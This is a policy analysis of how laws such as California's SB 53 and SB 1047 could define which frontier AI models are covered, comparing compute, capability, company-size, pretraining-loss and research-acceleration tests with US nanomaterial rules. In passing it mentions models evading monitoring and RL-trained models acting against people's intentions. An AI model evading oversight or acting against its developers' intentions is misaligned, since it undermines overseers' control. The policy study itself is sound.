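SB 53 originally let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, the bill's backers removed this power before the final vote and instead told the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations to the legislature. The analysis lists this among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Another raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and a third excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. That last change helped create the gap that Anthropic's disclosure exposed a year later.

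It is reasonable to leave the decision to legislators. The threshold determines which companies have legal duties, and an agency with broad discretion could extend a law far beyond what legislators agreed to. A company planning a training run also needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes. Anthropic proposes a compromise for national regulation, in which an agency would review at least once a year which developers are covered, with procedural and judicial safeguards against "overbroad discretion".

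Anthropic's proposal would also make the exact compute number less important. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would catch a rich laboratory with no product to sell, which a revenue test alone would miss. With these financial tests, the compute threshold could stay low without covering small start-ups, but the proposal would also exempt any small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

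California's Department of Technology must aim its recommendations at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. This suggests following the leading models, but "frontier" could mean the largest or the most capable. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition adopted in federal law, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. If Congress passed a bill with a threshold of 10^25, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same number.

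The department's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. The legislature would then have to pass a bill and the governor sign it. An ordinary California law passed that year takes effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold that matched that capability when the department recommended it would be six times too high when it took effect.

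## What could replace or supplement a scale threshold?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024, urges policymakers to be ready to replace a threshold's metric as well as update its value. It discusses thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of making the model (including training compute), the finished model's performance, and the model's impact (such as how many people use it).

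Two hypothetical models help compare the options. The small strong model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and performs as well as any model on the market. The large weak model took 3 × 10^26 operations, but because its developer used poor data and old methods, it performs like a leading model from two years earlier. A threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26 operations would cover the large weak model but miss the small strong one.

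A small, strong model is plausible. Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations in pretraining, more than three times as many as DeepSeek used for R1's base model.

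### Nanomaterials judged by their properties

Andrew Maynard wanted regulators to act on how a nanomaterial behaves, and two American agencies have partly done so. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2014), set out its approach in non-binding guidance, *Considering Whether an FDA-Regulated Product Involves the Application of Nanotechnology*. It gives its staff and companies two questions:

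- Has the manufacturer engineered the material to have an external dimension, or an internal or surface structure, of approximately 1 to 100 nm?
- Has the manufacturer engineered it to show properties or effects that come from its dimensions, even if those dimensions are as large as 1,000 nm?

The second question goes well beyond the EU definition. On a plain reading, it covers titanium dioxide pigment, whose whiteness depends on grains of 200 to 300 nm. It could also cover the 165 nm nanotubes that harmed mice, if their maker chose that width for a reason. A binding rule with the same wording would cover a great deal of ordinary pigment, but having a reviewer consider the question adds little work.

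The FDA applies both questions to everything it regulates, including cosmetics. They have led to more specific advice, such as guidance for drug makers, but the FDA confirmed in a later update that it still had no regulatory definition of "nanomaterial". The lack of a definition is tolerable for new drugs, because the agency reviews each one before sale and can apply the questions to the company's data. Most cosmetics need no such approval in the United States, so cosmetics companies largely answer the questions themselves. In Europe, by contrast, the duty to notify the Commission eventually led to twelve bans.

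The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2017 rule required companies to report, so the agency needed a test they could apply without a reviewer. A solid is reportable if it has particles of 1 to 100 nm and the company intentionally makes it to have "unique and novel properties" because of its size (EPA, 2017). Companies report once, giving the chemical's identity, production volume, uses, likely exposure and any available health and safety information. The EPA dropped a proposed exemption for zinc oxide and nanoclays. According to JD Supra, it also said that these criteria identify what to report and "do not establish a definition of nanoscale material".

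In *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule*, lawyers at the firm Wiley predicted that the rule would leave out many chemicals between 1 and 100 nm and bring in fewer reports than expected, and they welcomed this as a return to science. Fewer reports are helpful if the aim is to study materials that are really new, but a drawback if the aim is to learn what is on the market. A maker of carbon black, for example, could say in good faith that a property tyre companies have relied on for generations is not novel.

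The EPA's wording partly answers David Dana's objection that companies can plead ignorance of their materials' properties, since a manufacturer knows why it makes a powder that fine. But toxicologists worry about different properties from the ones manufacturers want, and the rule doesn't cover a powder that is toxic because it is fine if the manufacturer didn't intend that fineness.

The rule's results are harder to judge than its design. The EPA reports that it has reviewed more than 160 notices for nanoscale materials since 2005, but those fall under an older requirement to notify the agency before making a new chemical, so they don't show how many reports the 2017 rule produced.

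### Models judged by their capabilities

Biden's executive order contained a capability test as well as a compute threshold. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the order's main definition covered models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, even if safeguards stop users from using those abilities. The threshold of 10^26 operations was an interim substitute for this test.

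The maker of a powder chooses its properties in advance, but an AI developer mostly discovers a model's abilities by testing it after training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Testers give novices a simulation of the main steps, let some of them use the model, and measure how much more often those novices succeed than the others. Some developers publish frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards.

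Such an experiment is hard to turn into a legal threshold. Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent margin of error is about 17 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 37 points. If the legal limit were 15 points, this test couldn't show whether the model exceeded it. Halving the margin would take four times as many novices, and the developer would have to repeat the experiment for each important model.

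Standard question sets are cheaper, and Epoch AI combines many of them into a single index, but a general score can hide one dangerous skill. Also, once a model answers nearly every question in a set correctly, testers can no longer use that set to show that the model's ability is below some limit. By early 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for even tests that researchers had designed to be very difficult.

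Of the two invented models, a capability trigger correctly covers the small strong one and leaves out the large weak one, at least if the tests are good. But it does so only after training, which is too late to require the developer to protect the weights during training. A regulator who doubts a developer's results can test a released model without the developer's logs, an advantage that I think defenders of compute thresholds underrate.

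California's legislators tried to write a capability test that developers could apply before training. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with that much compute in 2024. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the second criterion would have reached models of about 2.8 × 10^24 operations by 2026, including the small strong model. By 2028 it would have reached about 8 × 10^22, which is below the level the European Commission uses as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. The comparison was also hard to make, because in mid-2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

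### Regulating the company

Accountants can check a company's revenue or research budget far more easily than anyone can check a model's abilities. SB 53 uses revenue for its upper tier, and the EPA's reporting rule does something roughly similar by treating small manufacturers differently. Ball's 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment goes further and argues for regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models.

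The case for company-wide rules became stronger when Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If a law covers everything a large developer builds, the developer doesn't escape its duties by training efficiently. Such rules also suit problems that aren't specific to one model, such as weak security or the careless use of AI agents inside the company.

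A rule of this kind would cover both invented models if a company with $2 billion in revenue trained them and neither if a start-up did, however dangerous the small strong model is. Revenue is also a poor sign of reach, because a developer can give its model away, as DeepSeek did when it let anyone download R1 for free. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year and includes affiliates. A fast-growing laboratory can therefore stay below the line for months after its sales rise sharply, while a retail chain that trained one mediocre model above 10^26 operations would count as a large frontier developer.

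A law could instead use the number of users, which is one of the criteria the European Commission may consider when it designates a model. The number is zero until release, and it misses models that a company uses only internally. It makes more sense for harms that grow with an audience, such as misinformation, than for a cyberattack that needs only one user.

### Limiting pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Developers would not cross a limit until researchers had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example, in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Such a limit stops development,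 whereas most compute thresholds only trigger reports and tests, so setting it too high or too low would do much more harm.

A loss limit accounts for some of the efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, because better data and methods lower a model's loss even if the developer uses no more operations. For this reason, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called a loss limit "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces.

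The recent figures also show that a limit might give little warning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's results for 13 models, which the company had tested on its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68. That would take about 11 months at the earlier rate and less than seven weeks at the later one.

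The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises three objections that Anthropic's Kaplan raised to using loss as a limit, although he called loss an excellent research tool.

**Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5 despite its higher loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model loss, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, a loss limit could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, particularly once a limit left companies with no way to improve their models except without lowering loss.

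Kaplan argues that a developer could easily raise a model's measured loss, making the model look less capable without weakening it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. If the model assigns Z zero probability, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was an evasion or an honest experiment.

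**A limit could push companies towards riskier training.** If developers can't improve pretraining, they will probably do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which models practise), and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents.

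Kaplan works for a competitor, but the objections don't depend on trusting him, since Pachocki had himself named advances outside pretraining as a challenge. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's further objection that developers could spend the pause finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues worry that someone could steal those unused methods, or that a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. They still think a loss limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party enforced it, and that this party could make companies' results comparable by testing all their models on one shared set of text.

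A loss limit applies to the small strong model if its developer found a better way to pretrain it, because its loss is then low, but the limit may miss the model if the improvement came from reinforcement learning. If the large model is weak because poor data left it with a high loss, the limit probably won't apply, which is the right result. But the limit would stop a model that was weak only because it had little reinforcement learning.

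### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

According to Faisal, Kaplan would track loss along with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last has no counterpart in nanomaterials, because a nanomaterial doesn't help its maker design the next one. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish likewise wants rules to account for both research speed and the size of individual training runs.

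METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside attempt to measure such acceleration. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the change.

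METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An estimate like this is useful to the public, but if doubling its research speed triggered legal duties for a company, the company would have good grounds to dispute the estimate, and outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

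Anthropic has proposed a more direct measure, the share of AI research that AI performs. How much a given share speeds up research also depends on how long projects spend waiting for experiments. Suppose that half of a project's duration is researchers' work and the other half is waiting. If AI instantly does 60 percent of the researchers' work, the project takes 70 percent as long as before, so research is about 1.4 times as fast. Without the waiting, it would be 2.5 times as fast.

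This measure covers the small strong model if its developer uses it for research, and leaves out the large weak model, which wouldn't help much with that work. It would miss a strong model that criminals used for hacking but nobody used for AI research. It is better suited to rules about what companies do internally, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days before using a newly trained frontier model for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a related speed limit among Amodei's five principles for legislation, along with testing and evaluators with the same access as employees. Those evaluators could see the evidence that METR had to leave out.

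### Combining tests

How a law combines two tests matters as much as which tests it uses. The FDA may look more closely at a product if the answer to either of its two questions is yes, so the second question widens its reach. The EPA requires both small size and novel properties, so the second test narrows its rule. SB 1047 switched from the first design to the second within months. The May 2024 version covered models that met either the compute test or the performance test, while the final version covered only models that met both the compute test and a cost test.

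| Design | Example | Small strong model | Large weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute or expected performance | SB 1047, May 2024 | covered | covered |
| Compute and training cost | SB 1047, final version | missed | probably missed by late 2026 |
| Compute, with exceptions both ways | EU AI Act | covered only if the Commission designates it | covered unless the developer shows it poses no systemic risk |
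| Compute and company size | Anthropic's federal proposal | missed | covered if the developer is large |
| Low compute line, then capability tests | not yet law | covered, with heavy duties | tested, then light duties |

The final version of SB 1047 could have missed both models by late 2026. By Jack Clark's method, without his allowance for breakdowns, training the large weak model would have cost about $208 million in early 2024. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same training would cost about $80 million by late 2026, below the bill's $100 million threshold.

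The EU's design can classify both a small, strong model and a large, weak one correctly, but only if officials learn about the first and the developer of the second argues its case. A low compute threshold depends less on anyone noticing a particular model. A law might require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^24 operations to report the total and run a short set of standard tests, and reserve audits and security rules for models that score high on tests of dangerous capabilities. The Commission's scientific advisers proposed a similar stepwise check for nanomaterials in 2010.

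Clark's estimate and the same fall in prices imply that a run of 10^24 operations now costs about $400,000, so this filter would cover some university laboratories and many small companies. The tests would have to be cheap. If a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage and testing would prevent a tenth of it on average, tests costing $50,000 per model would be worthwhile as long as at least one model in 2,000 was dangerous. Requiring a full audit at 10^24 operations would be much harder to defend.

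A low threshold would also become outdated. With sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, a developer could build the equivalent of the small strong model with less than 10^24 operations after about 11 months. But officials could detect this from their test results. If models just above the threshold began to do well on tests for dangerous capabilities, the threshold would be too high, and officials could check by testing a few released models from below it.
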